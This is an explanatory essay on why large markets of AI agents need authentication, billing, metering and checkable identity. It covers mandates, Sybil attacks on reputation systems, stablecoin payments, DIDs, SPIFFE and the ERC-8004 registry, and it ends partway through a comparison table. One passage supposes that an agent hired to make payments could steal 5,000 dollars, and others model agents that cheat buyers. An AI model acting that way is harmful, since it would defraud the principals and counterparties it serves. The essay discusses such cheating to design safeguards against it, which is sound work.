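# Authentication and billing as prerequisites for large-scale markets of AI agents

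## One purchase by an agent, and the terms needed to follow it

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions for someone, such as looking things up, writing, booking and, increasingly, buying. Agents that trade with one another, or with people and firms, make up an agent market. Software companies have published shared protocols for the communication this trade requires. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents from different makers hand each other tasks. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025), a paper from a group at Google DeepMind, argues that such protocols are necessary for cooperation between agents but not sufficient, because a large market of agents first needs "reliable solutions for authentication and billing".

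The claim takes up part of one sentence in a long paper, and that sentence defines neither authentication nor billing. In the surrounding pages, Tomašev and colleagues explain how authentication could work. They would give each agent a decentralised identifier, which the agent or its owner controls without any central registry and which leads to a file containing the agent's public keys. The agent could then sign its transactions, and others could check the signatures. They say far less about billing. The best guide to it is a proposal they cite in the same paragraph, Cui, Cheng and colleagues' directory of agent services (2025). *AgentDNS* treats authentication and billing as a single practical obstacle. Each vendor requires its own API key, a secret string that identifies a customer's software. A developer has to install every key by hand, and somebody has to arrange payment with each vendor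 separately, so an agent cannot find a new paid service and start using it.

Cui and colleagues propose a hub between agents and vendors. The agent logs in once, the user pays money in beforehand, and the hub deducts the cost of each use and passes the money on to the vendors. This differs from what the DeepMind group has in mind, because the vendor recognises the hub and may never learn which agent is asking. In both designs, a seller must be able to recognise a buyer it has never dealt with, bill that buyer for its use and collect payment, without a person setting things up first. Whether every large market needs all of this depends on what the agents trade and with whom.

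### A market report for 17 dollars

Suppose a user gives a research agent 20 dollars and asks for a market report. The agent queries a commercial database, pays to use a language model, and hires a second agent to translate.

| Step | Cost | Who must recognise whom | Quantity to agree | Money that moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User sets the budget | up to $20 | The agent must know that the order comes from the user | The ceiling, and what the money may go on | None yet, or $20 into an account the agent controls |
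| 2,000 database queries at 0.4 cents | $8 | Database company and research agent | How many queries count | $8 to the database company |
| Model use | $4 | Model provider and research agent | How much text the model processed | $4 to the model provider |
| Translation | $5 | Two agents that have never met | One translation, good enough to use | $5 to whoever runs the translation agent |
| Agent delivers the report | $17 in all | Nobody new | The total, against the budget | $3 stays with the user or goes back |

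The user is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The database company, the model provider and the translation agent are counterparties, the other side of each trade. The user remains responsible when software does the work. As Gong (2026) stresses in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, the legal principal is still a person or an institution even when a program does all the acting.

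"Gives 20 dollars" can mean two things. The user may move the money into an account that the agent controls, or may keep it and allow the agent to spend up to that amount. The second is delegation, in which a principal or an agent passes limited authority to another agent. In a larger example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice lets her agent trade up to 50,000 dollars between two set times, after which the permission lapses automatically. Sellers will want evidence of such a permission, and the usual proposal is a mandate, a signed record of what a user allows an agent to buy and how it may pay. A mandate also limits the user's loss if the work goes wrong, a use that a later Google DeepMind paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), emphasizes.

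The agent next contacts the database company, which sees a request from an unknown program. The company must answer two questions, which *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) phrases as "Who are you?" and "What are you allowed to do?" Authentication answers the first by checking that a message comes from the holder of a known key or account. Authorisation answers the second by deciding whether that party may do a particular thing, in this case run 2,000 queries at somebody's expense.

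Strangers usually authenticate each other with key pairs. A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The agent's software uses the private key to compute a digital signature, a short string that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. Signing software usually signs a hash of the message rather than the whole message. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that is always the same for the same data, and in practice nobody can make two different texts with the same hash. If the database company keeps the hash of the agent's order, it can show months later that nobody has altered the order since.

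A valid signature proves only that somebody used a key. The database company may know that one key signed all 2,000 queries and still not know whom to bill. Attribution means establishing which principal is responsible for an action, and Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, treat the missing step from authentication to attribution as a main weakness of existing systems. An account name is not enough either, because, as Gong points out, one account can host several agents and one agent can work for several principals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) sketches how attribution could work. An investigator reads the signature on a purchase, finds the token (here, a digital pass) that authorised it, and follows the chain of delegations back to a master key and the human principal behind it. If nobody ever tied the master key to a person, the investigator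 can trace the purchase only as far as the key.

Metering means measuring use, here by counting the queries the database answers. The count can be disputed. If 40 of the 2,000 queries time out, the two sides may disagree over 16 cents. Billing turns the count into an amount owed by a named party, in this case 8 dollars owed by the user for 2,000 queries at 0.4 cents each. The model provider meters tokens, which are less visible than queries. Tokens here are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Gong warns against confusing them with blockchain tokens, which are units of value on a ledger. An agent can use up text tokens while paying with blockchain tokens.

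The translation is a different sort of purchase. It is a single item at a fixed price, and no meter can measure its quality, but the research agent can look at the translator's past work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using credentials for this, which are signed statements about an agent or principal that others can check. A marketplace might certify that the translator has completed its earlier jobs, though the certificate is useful only to a buyer who trusts the marketplace. The obvious way to cheat is a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities to pose as many parties. The translator's operator could set up a hundred agents to hire the translator and praise it, which would take little effort because a new identity may require only a new key pair.

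An agent that hires the translator at a fixed price gives it no authority over the user's money, but it would give it some by letting it look up terms in the database at the user's expense. *Intelligent AI Delegation* requires an agent that delegates further to pass on only those of its own permissions that are needed for the sub-task. This limits the damage a compromised translator can do to what those permissions allow.

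### How the money moves

A card payment has two steps. In the first, card authorisation, the seller asks the buyer's bank, through a network such as Visa or Mastercard, whether the payment may go ahead, and the bank answers at once. The second is settlement, the final movement of money that discharges a debt. Here the money moves between the banks, typically some days later according to Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino. Until then the database company has an approval but has not been paid.

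A blockchain is an append-only ledger that many computers maintain together without a central operator. The owner of a balance moves it by signing an instruction with a private key, and the network checks the signature and records the transfer. An agent that holds a key can therefore pay without a bank account. Many blockchain tokens change too much in price for quoting a query at 0.4 cents, so proposals for agents mostly use stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Issuers of the large stablecoins, including USDC and USDT, back them with reserves of ordinary money.

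Such payments often involve a facilitator or a payment channel. A facilitator is a service that checks a buyer's signed payment and submits it to the blockchain for the seller, so the seller does not need to run blockchain software. A payment channel lets two parties exchange many signed payment updates and settle only the last. With a payment channel, the research agent would sign a new running total after every query (0.4 cents, then 0.8, then 1.2), and the database company would submit only the final total of 8 dollars.

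### What payment systems expect of a buyer

This matters mainly because an agent can't pay the way its user does. The payment systems people use depend on habits that only people have.

AP2, a protocol for agent payments that Google launched in 2025, is based on the observation that today's payment systems assume a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website. That click shows consent, and signs of human behavior around it help prevent fraud. Payment processors study how a visitor's browser behaves, and they treat rapid strings of transactions, like those the research agent produces, as suspicious. Asking the user to approve each purchase would restore the click but would be impractical. At five seconds each, approving 2,000 queries would take nearly three hours, for 8 dollars' worth of data.

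Sellers also expect someone to have opened an account by hand. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino describe a fictional entrepreneur, Sam, launching a small software product. To buy a web address, he enters an email address, a password, his contact details and a card number, then a code sent to his phone. The company that rents him servers asks for much the same. The research agent's user could open accounts this way with the database and the model provider, as many users of agents do. This does not work for the translator, because the agent picks it halfway through the job and it may have no sign-up page. Gong similarly argues that a firm can sign a data contract, open a vendor account and approve invoices, but an agent that needs one answer from one service cannot wait for these steps.

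Sellers let charges add up and bill monthly largely because small card payments are uneconomical. A typical card charge carries a fixed fee of about 30 cents plus a percentage, and 30 cents is 75 times the price of one query. Billing later amounts to lending to the customer, which is reasonable when the customer will still be there at the end of the month, but the research agent may have shut down within the hour. Sellers can ask for prepaid credit instead, but that moves the risk to the buyer and ties up the buyer's money. If each of the three sellers required a deposit of 10 dollars, a budget of 20 dollars would not cover them.

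Card networks have begun to adapt. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets an agent pay with a stand-in for the card number, within limits the cardholder has set. Zhang and colleagues object that every purchase still needs its own authorisation. This objection is much stronger for the 2,000 queries than for the single translation.

Their survey divides an agent's payment into four stages. In discovery, the agent finds a service and fixes the terms. In authorisation, the system checks the payment against the limits set by the principal. Execution moves the money, and accounting links the payment record to what the agent ordered and received. The survey considers only blockchains, but the difficulties in the market report come up in the same order.

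## When a market needs identity, metering or both

Many everyday trades need neither identity nor metering. Someone who buys a newspaper with coins stays anonymous, and nobody counts the pages they read. Tomašev and colleagues think that large agent markets are different, partly because of reputation. They argue that in a robust reputation system, the long-term benefits of good standing would outweigh an agent's immediate gain from deceit. Whether they do depends on a few factors, above all whether an agent that cheats can change its name.

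### Cheating once and coming back

Suppose a buyer orders from the same seller every round, and the seller earns a profit of b in each honest round. In any round the seller can take the payment and deliver nothing, which earns it g more than an honest round, but the buyer then never comes back. The seller's choice depends on how much it values later income, which economists express with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payment due next round is worth δ times the same payment now, because the seller is impatient or the next round may never happen.

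An honest seller collects b + δb + δ²b and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − δ). A cheat collects b + g and then nothing. Honesty pays at least as well when

b/(1 − δ) ≥ b + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(g + b).

With g = 5 and b = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. A seller with δ = 0.9 expects 10 from honest trade and 6 from cheating, so it stays honest. At δ = 0.8, honest trade brings only 5, so the seller cheats. A seller that expects to shut down within the hour has a low δ, so this kind of discipline works badly on it.

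All of this assumes that the buyer recognises the seller. If a seller that cheats can return under a new name, and buyers treat the new name like any other, it loses nothing by cheating and earns 6 in every round instead of 1. At δ = 0.9, its discounted total is 60 instead of 10, and raising δ does not reverse the comparison.

Charging F for each new name can restore honesty. A seller that cheats gains g now, pays F next round for a new name, and then has the same prospects as before it cheated. That payment is equivalent to δF today, so the seller stays honest when g ≤ δF. With g = 5 and δ = 0.9, F must be at least 5/0.9, or about 5.56.

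An honest newcomer who expects 10 from the market will pay 5.56 to get in. Honest newcomers can afford the necessary fee exactly when δ is at least g/(g + b), so an entry fee works wherever permanent names would have worked. The fee shuts out sellers who want only a little business, because seven honest rounds are worth 5.22 today and a seller needs eight to recover it. Instead of paying, a newcomer could work eight rounds for nothing, while buyers trust it with nothing worth stealing. It would give up 5.70, which is also enough.

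In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how much a whole market loses through this suspicion of newcomers, using examples from the early web such as eBay and online support groups. In each period of their model, players pair off at random and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Both earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, new players replace a fraction α of the existing ones. Everyone can see the full history of every name, new names are free, and players occasionally cheat by mistake.

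If names were fixed, players could punish anyone who had cheated in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else, and the average payoff would be close to the maximum of 1. If players can replace their names for free, this strategy fails because a cheat can come back looking like a newcomer. Free names would do no harm in a market where nobody ever made a mistake, because all players could deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating for good after a single cheat. In a large market where players do make mistakes, this threat is useless because one mistake would end cooperation for everybody.

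Friedman and Resnick describe an arrangement called "paying your dues", which still works when participants make mistakes. Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, and newcomers put up with it. With α = 0.1 and a large market, veterans would cheat newcomers in about 58 percent of periods, just often enough that nobody wants to cheat and start again as a newcomer. The dues serve the same purpose as F, but nobody has to collect them.

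The main theorem is that no other arrangement does noticeably better when the market is large and mistakes are rare. The best average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who change each period. That is 0.947 when α is 0.1 and 0.889 when α is 0.2. The theorem holds because veterans must do better than newcomers by some minimum margin, or someone will cheat and return as a newcomer. Taking from newcomers creates that margin with the smallest loss in average payoff, since the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses.

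Strangers do trade without identity in the model, though newcomers bear a loss. Over a lifetime, each player loses only about half the profit of one cooperative round. The loss is small partly because a cheat gains only 1, the profit of a single honest round, while the seller above gained five times that. The theorem also covers only values of α below 0.3, and agents that exist for one task and then vanish would push α far above that.

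Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for names, but objected that the same fee burdens some people more than others. If a dollar matters a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones, a fee large enough to keep the wealthy honest keeps the poor out. A company with ten thousand agents and a student with one script differ in much the same way. Friedman and Resnick prefer names that people cannot replace. An intermediary certifies at most one name per person for each market, and a cryptographic technique called a blind signature prevents it from learning which name it has certified. A market can then hold participants to their past conduct without knowing their legal names.

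A fixed fee also becomes a weaker deterrent as a successful seller handles more money. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent whose business grows with its reputation. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but also more to take. They derive conditions under which the amount it can take grows faster than the amount it can lose, so temptation rises with reputation. With the numbers used here, a seller whose orders grow until g is 50 needs an entry cost of 55.6, so the earlier 5.56 is no longer enough to deter cheating.

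A deposit proportional to the money a seller holds would grow with the amount it could steal. Suppose a seller could steal everything buyers entrust to it, earns a 10 percent fee, and can start again at no cost. Leaving aside the cost of tying up capital, Gatta and colleagues' formula gives a deposit of about 90 percent of the money entrusted. Locking up that much also makes honest business less attractive.

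### Many names at once

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players can change names but cannot write each other's histories. An operator with a hundred names can use some of them to write the histories of others. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that in practice nobody can prevent one operator from holding many names without a central authority. He had in mind file-sharing networks, which keep copies of a file on several computers in case one fails. The copies give little protection if all the computers turn out to be one.

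In his model, participants know each other only through messages. He assumes that every message arrives and the cryptography works, so that the attack cannot be blamed on a poor network. If no authority vouches for anyone, the holders of two names can prove they are separate parties only by doing something together that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one.

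Douceur proves four results about such tests. An attacker with as much computing power as a thousand of the weakest participants can pass as a thousand participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass them one after another and collect unlimited names. Letting accepted participants vouch for new ones does not help, because if five vouchers are enough, five colluding attackers can admit as many false names as they like. Under the same rule, if honest participants do not test at the same time as one another, even a weak attacker gains one name for every five of them, or 200 names among 1,000.

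These results concern what it takes to tell parties apart, not whether a given market needs to. A market can skip this if its rules don't depend on how many names take part. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but Douceur offers no way for the authority to make sure that each party receives only one certificate. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which may be slow and costly in a large system.

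Agent markets that rely on ratings count names, and false names are cheap. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, put the cost of manipulating a median reputation in active marketplaces at 0.27 cents. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents risk on strangers, gives a median fee for posting one feedback record of 5.5 cents on the Ethereum blockchain and 0.42 cents on BNB Chain. If the sums in the example are dollars, the $5.56 that should deter a cheat would pay for more than 1,300 records on BNB Chain.

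The problem also affects smaller trades. Suppose a seller charges one cent and delivers nothing. At δ = 0.9, a new reputation would have to cost 1.1 cents to keep the seller honest. Faking one costs about a quarter of that, and the seller can use the same fake on many buyers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a verified principal, so that others can see when one person is behind a hundred satisfied customers.

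### Why measure use

The argument for metering dates back at least to 1988, when Miller and Drexler proposed in *Markets and Computation* that programs buy processor time and memory from one another. They criticized round-robin scheduling, a common way of sharing a processor that gives every running process an equal turn. If ten users run one process each, each user gets a tenth of the processor's time. If one of them starts nine more processes, that user gets 10 of every 19 turns, or 53 percent. Everyone else's work slows down, and the user who caused the slowdown pays nothing. This is the same attack that Douceur described fourteen years later, applied to a processor.

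Under this proposal, the owner of a machine charges each program for what it uses, and each program passes the charge on to whoever requested the work, until the bill reaches the person at the end of the chain. If everyone pays the same price per unit, ten processes that use one unit each owe the same as one process that uses ten. Users then gain nothing by creating extra names, so metering removes the owner's need to know how many users there are. A free allowance for each new customer would restore the incentive to create extra names.

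Prices also guide decisions that nobody can make centrally. A program that has computed a result can store it or recompute it when someone asks. Miller and Drexler's rule is to store it as long as the hourly cost of storage is less than the expected requests per hour times the cost of recomputing. If recomputing costs 0.4 cents and three requests arrive each hour, storage is worth up to 1.2 cents an hour. Once other programs bid the price of memory above that, this program should give up its memory, and it needs no information about who wants the memory or why. If nobody meters memory use and charges for it, the program has no incentive to release the memory.

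The argument requires somebody to measure use and charge it to whoever caused it. The charge can come out of a prepaid balance as easily as from a named customer. Miller and Drexler worried about moving money between machines that do not trust each other. They knew of no secure way to do this without a trusted third machine acting as a bank, but blockchains later offered a way.

Miller and Drexler also limited their proposal, because for small enough transactions even the simplest accounting costs more than it saves. They expected some programs to work like departments in a firm, which pass goods along without invoices, forming "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". A company whose own agents share a budget may not need billing between them.

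Metering does not determine who should get a scarce resource. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, points out that agents now have protocols for tools, payment and identity, but that none of these does so either. If a thousand identified agents with money want the last slot on a processor at a fixed price, the first to arrive gets it. Miller and Drexler would auction the slot instead. Auctions also have a limit that perfect identity and billing would not remove. Aldridge cites a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite, which shows that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no voluntary trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

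### Trades that do without

Cash is the most obvious objection to this. If goods and money change hands at the same moment, and the buyer can see what it is getting, then g is 0 and honesty holds at any discount factor. x402 offers agents something similar. The buyer attaches a signed payment to its request, and the seller answers after collecting the payment. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, runs a marketplace of x402 services and tells developers that they need no accounts or API keys because "the payment is the authentication".

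A seller that collects before it delivers cannot lose money to a buyer that disappears, so it has little use for the buyer's name. The payment must still be authenticated, but the blockchain network does this for the seller by checking that the signature comes from whoever controls the money. The signature must also apply to the particular thing bought, which *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists among the security requirements of x402.

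The comparison with cash is weaker for the buyer, because it pays before it sees the goods and so takes on the risk of being cheated. Circle's marketplace therefore lets buyers stay anonymous but monitors sellers. The company continuously checks each seller's payout wallet against sanctions lists, tests whether the services respond, and removes those that fail. These checks do little to establish quality. In a paper from Circle's own research group, Ramji and colleagues note that in an open market anyone can list a service under any description, so buyers cannot tell reliable sellers from fraudulent ones.

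When prices are low, a buyer can look for a good seller by trying several. If one listing in ten is genuine and each trial costs a cent, finding a genuine one costs ten cents on average. For this to work, the buyer must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which is hard for data it can't check any other way. It must also be able to find the same seller again, so the seller needs a lasting address.

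Buyers also need a lasting identifier, because with payment alone, a buyer that returns for an item it has already bought must pay again. x402's *Sign-In-With-X (SIWX)* extension fixes this by letting the buyer prove that it controls the wallet that paid. When x402's developers released its second version, they justified reusable sessions by saying that paying for each request would be too slow or expensive for heavy uses such as running a language model.

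Sellers have combined identity and metering in different ways. In Alchemy's *Agent Authentication and Payment*, an agent signs in with its wallet, spends prepaid credits and buys more through x402 when they run out. OpenSea's *x402 Micropayments* also uses the x402 exchange for free tools, with the amount set to zero, so the signature proves only who is calling. Both sellers identify an agent only by a lasting key. Payment in advance therefore removes the need for a legal name. It is enough for a single purchase, but repeated dealings still require a way to recognise the other side.

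A closed platform vouches for everyone it admits, so buyer and seller need not authenticate each other if both trust the platform. The hub that Cui and colleagues proposed for paid services would work this way. The platform is then the authority that Douceur said was necessary. According to Gatta and colleagues, it can suspend members, keep their transaction histories, and ask for verified payment details or business documents. These measures make it harder to start again under a new identity.

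A closed platform still checks identity, but only once, when it admits a member. This is often the cheapest way to establish identity, though it has drawbacks as the market grows. Ramji and colleagues observe that human reviewers fall behind as services multiply, and that everyone comes to depend on one authority's judgement. Agents on two platforms can trade only if the platforms accept each other's members. Tomašev and colleagues mention a more drastic possibility, a law forbidding all trade with unregistered agents. That would in effect make the whole market a closed platform and end anonymous purchases such as those x402 allows.

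The last objection to metering is that many services are free or charge a flat fee, and their sellers measure nothing. This works when one more use costs the seller almost nothing, or when customers are people, who get tired, unlike agents. At 0.4 cents a query, a 20-dollar subscription covers 5,000 queries, which an agent sending one every second uses up in 83 minutes. The seller will soon set a cap, which requires counting queries. A flat fee also makes identity more important, because the seller must know who has subscribed and whether ten agents are sharing one login. Free services with a limit per user face the round-robin problem again, since an agent that reaches the limit can open another account.

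Miller and Drexler also objected to flat prices because occasional users pay as much as heavy ones and may stay away, while heavy users pay nothing for additional use and run jobs of little value. But they noted that accounting has a cost too. When metering costs more than the waste it would prevent, a seller does better without it.

### Matching the safeguards to the trade

Most of what a trade needs depends on who moves first and how much the other side could gain by walking away. When a seller extends credit, it moves first, and a dishonest buyer gains the whole unpaid bill. A key is poor protection because the buyer can abandon it. The seller needs both a principal it can find and recourse, meaning some way to recover money or impose a loss after a trade goes wrong.

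Irreversible services are harder because the possible harm may be unrelated to the price. An agent hired for a few dollars to make payments from an account may be able to steal 5,000. With g = 5,000 and b = 1, reputation keeps it honest only if δ is at least 0.9998. At δ = 0.9, deterring it would take an entry cost of over 5,500, which no honest newcomer expecting 10 would pay. The remaining safeguards are a principal who is liable for the damage or a deposit as large as the damage could be. Miller and Drexler suggested such a cash bond for newcomers without a record, and noted that both sides must then trust a third party to hold the money and judge the work.

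| Kind of trade | Identity | Metering | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant prepaid goods, such as one database query paid for in the request | Buyer: none beyond a valid payment. Seller: a lasting address, or a marketplace that screens it | Only a count of one | Little; the buyer risks one price and can go elsewhere |
| Credit, such as a month of queries billed afterwards | Buyer: a principal the seller can find and bill. Seller: a lasting name | Yes, with records both sides can check | The seller needs a claim on the principal, or a deposit that covers the unpaid balance |
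| Irreversible services, such as moving money or deleting files | Buyer: proof that its principal gave the order. Seller: an accountable principal, or a large enough deposit | Seldom for the price, but a record of what the agent did | Essential, and sized to the possible harm, not the price |
| Repeated supply, such as model use throughout a long job | Both sides: a lasting key; no legal name while the buyer prepays | Yes, if use varies; a flat fee needs a cap | A refund of unused credit; otherwise either side can stop |

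## Giving an agent an identity others can check

When a program sends a request to the database company in the market report, the program's name could identify that particular run, the software, the version of the language model it uses, the company that operates it, or the user who pays for what it does. The database company learns something different in each case.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one history. The ID contains a unique string and any useful attributes, such as test results or past incidents. The paper assigns IDs to instances because two instances of the same system can behave differently, for example when an attacker hijacks one of them. API keys usually identify a user or a device instead, and each works with only one service, so a second seller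 cannot use them to learn that an agent has already caused trouble at the first.

| What the name stands for | What the database company learns | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| One running instance | Which queries belong to the same job, and whether that job has caused trouble elsewhere | Whom to bill, unless somebody links the instance to a user |
| A model version | Test results and known incidents for everything built on that model | Which of the model's many users is asking, and with what instructions |
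| The operator's software | Which company runs the agent, and whom to ask to shut it down | Whether the user ordered the purchase |
| The principal | Whom to bill or sue | Which of the principal's agents acted |

Gong wants a single identity to link the operator, the agent's web address, the model or software version, the wallet, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. These change at different speeds, so somebody has to decide when a changed agent needs a new ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company running AI systems should keep the old ID when a user reloads a saved session, and issue a new system identifier when someone retrains the model on extra data. When an agent starts further agents, their IDs should link back to the original, so that investigators can trace any of them to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that tracing internet addresses might also lead investigators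 to the user, though more slowly, and that a user can break a link by copying text from one session into another by hand.

An attacker could alter an agent's ID on the way to the seller, forge one in a trusted issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and the issuer's digital signature lets the seller detect forgeries. Reuse is harder to stop because a copied ID looks exactly like the original, so the agent has to prove, at the time of the purchase, that it holds a secret key that belongs with the ID.

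### Keys that an organisation vouches for

The most mature way to give an agent an identity others can check is workload identity, which companies use on their networks to give each running program its own name and key. It relies on certificates, which are signed statements in which an authority ties a name to a public key. Browsers use certificates to recognise websites. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed ten standards and guidelines that bear on agents and rated only those for workload identity, chiefly SPIFFE, ready for production.

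Suppose the company that operates the research agent uses SPIFFE. When the agent's process starts, an identity service checks, for example, which machine and cloud account it runs on, then issues it a short-lived certificate. When the agent connects to the database company, it presents the certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The database company checks that an authority it accepts signed the certificate, that the certificate has not expired, and that the agent's signature matches the public key in the certificate. To revoke the identity, the operator stops renewing the certificate.

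An operator can revoke an agent's identity by not renewing its certificate. The operator doesn't have to notify sellers, but the certificate stays valid until it expires. If certificates last an hour, a thief who copies the agent's private key can use it for up to an hour. Shorter lifetimes reduce that time but require more certificates. An operator with 10,000 agents issues 240,000 certificates a day if each lasts an hour, and about 2.9 million if each lasts five minutes.

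The method works less well between companies, because the database company has no reason to accept the authority of a startup it has never heard of. Similarly, OAuth, the usual way of letting software act on a user's account, works well inside one organisation but may fall short across several, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. Workload identity also "authenticates the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it, so it reveals little about the agent inside the process.

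### Identifiers that the owner controls

Tomašev and colleagues would give agents decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which need no such authority. A DID is a line of text such as did:example:123, whose middle part names the method for looking up its file of public keys. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (2026), a draft World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard by Sporny, Longley and colleagues, calls this file the DID document. It may be stored on a blockchain or in an ordinary database, and whoever controls the DID can change it. The controller may be a person, an organisation or autonomous software.

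A DID by itself shows only that the same key holder has come back. Proof of anything else has to come from credentials that others issue. In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system for agents that combines DIDs with such credentials.

The owner creates two key pairs. The administrative key can change the DID document, and the operational key signs the agent's everyday messages, so someone who steals the operational key cannot take over the identity. The owner registers the DID on a blockchain, and the agent asks an issuer for credentials. The issuer checks the agent's claims, starting by asking the owner to sign a statement that the agent is theirs. To find out which model the agent uses, the issuer sends the agent a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the model puts into its text. It also calls the agent's tools to see whether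 they work, and runs benchmark tests.

To check the research agent later, the translator sends a random number that it will never reuse. The agent returns its credentials and the number, signed with the operational key. The translator looks up the DID, finds the public key and checks the signature. Because the number is new, the reply can't be a recording of an earlier one. The translator then checks that it trusts the issuer of each credential, that the issuer's signature is genuine, that the credential concerns this agent, and that it has not expired.

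Xu and colleagues did not test revoking a credential before it expires, but the W3C has a finished standard for this. Under Longley, Sporny and Steele's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2025), the issuer publishes a list with one bit for each credential and sets that bit to 1 if it revokes the credential. Each credential states its position in the list. A list of the minimum length, 131,072 positions, takes up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials.

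The length of the list protects privacy. A seller downloads the whole list and reads one bit, so the issuer learns only that somebody is checking one of 131,072 credentials. If each credential had its own status page, the issuer would learn where the agent was shopping every time a seller looked. An issuer can set how long sellers should keep their copy, but a seller with a day-old list may accept a credential that the issuer revoked an hour ago. The agent may also supply the list so that the seller never contacts the issuer, but a dishonest agent would supply the oldest copy that hasn't expired.

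### What AgentDID costs in time and money

Xu and colleagues ran their system from a virtual machine with 24 processor cores on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. They registered 100 identities one after another. Registering an identity took 15.4 seconds and would have cost about 88 cents on the real network, at average prices from December 2024 to November 2025. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain to respond. The full procedure took about 13.5 seconds. It also required the agent to do a small task, to show that it was working, and compared both sides' records of the conversation.

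These figures are acceptable for an agent that seldom has to identify itself. One registration costs as much as 220 database queries. If the database company repeated the 6.5-second check for each of the agent's 2,000 queries, the agent would spend more than three and a half hours identifying itself. It would make more sense for the company to check once and remember the result for the rest of the job.

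Xu and colleagues also increased the number of agent pairs checking each other simultaneously from 1 to 50, and completed checks rose from 0.07 to 3.25 per second. This is weak evidence for their claim that the system scales. A check takes a single pair 13.5 seconds, and if the pairs spend most of that time waiting, 50 of them running side by side would complete about 3.7 checks per second. The test did not find the load at which the system slows down badly, and 50 pairs is far fewer than the millions of agents they have in mind.

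### Public registries and Agent Cards

A buyer that needs a translator must find one before it can check anything about it. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent's operator describes it in an Agent Card, a file published at a standard place on the operator's website. In *Towards Multi-Agent Economies*, Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper (2025) list the card's required contents, including a name, a description, a web address, a version and a list of skills. They point out that A2A does not specify how agents find the cards of strangers, and propose storing the cards on a blockchain.

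ERC-8004, a protocol that launched on Ethereum in January 2026, stores a pointer instead. Anyone can register an agent by sending a transaction, and the owner receives a numbered token that points to a registration file. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification lets this file list the agent's Agent Card, DID and wallet. To check the translator, the research agent looks up its number, opens the file and follows the link to the card. It should then check that the card links back to the same number, because otherwise an impostor could register a well-known company's address. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) left this check to the user.

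No authority vouches for the entry, so none can revoke it. The owner can change the file or transfer the token to someone else. Ratings are attached to the number, so anyone who buys a well-rated number also gets its ratings.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all 173,473 registrations made on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service. On Ethereum, 53 percent led to no file, and nearly half came from transactions that registered several agents at once. Some of this is legitimate, since some platforms register agents for their users. Still, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are at work.

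The registry's ratings are even less reliable. An earlier version of the specification expected the rated agent to sign a permission for each reviewer, but the contracts now in use let any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators post a rating, even if it has bought nothing. Ratings also have no fixed scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would pull that average to zero. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour. Without those reviewers, 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base would have no valid ratings left. The specification warns against plain averages and expects independent services to filter the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet.

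| Method | Whom the seller must trust | Who can see what | Cost | When a bad identity stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates and workload identity | The authority that signed, and the operator behind it | The seller usually learns the operator's name; outsiders learn nothing | Little per certificate, but the operator must run an identity service | When the certificate expires |
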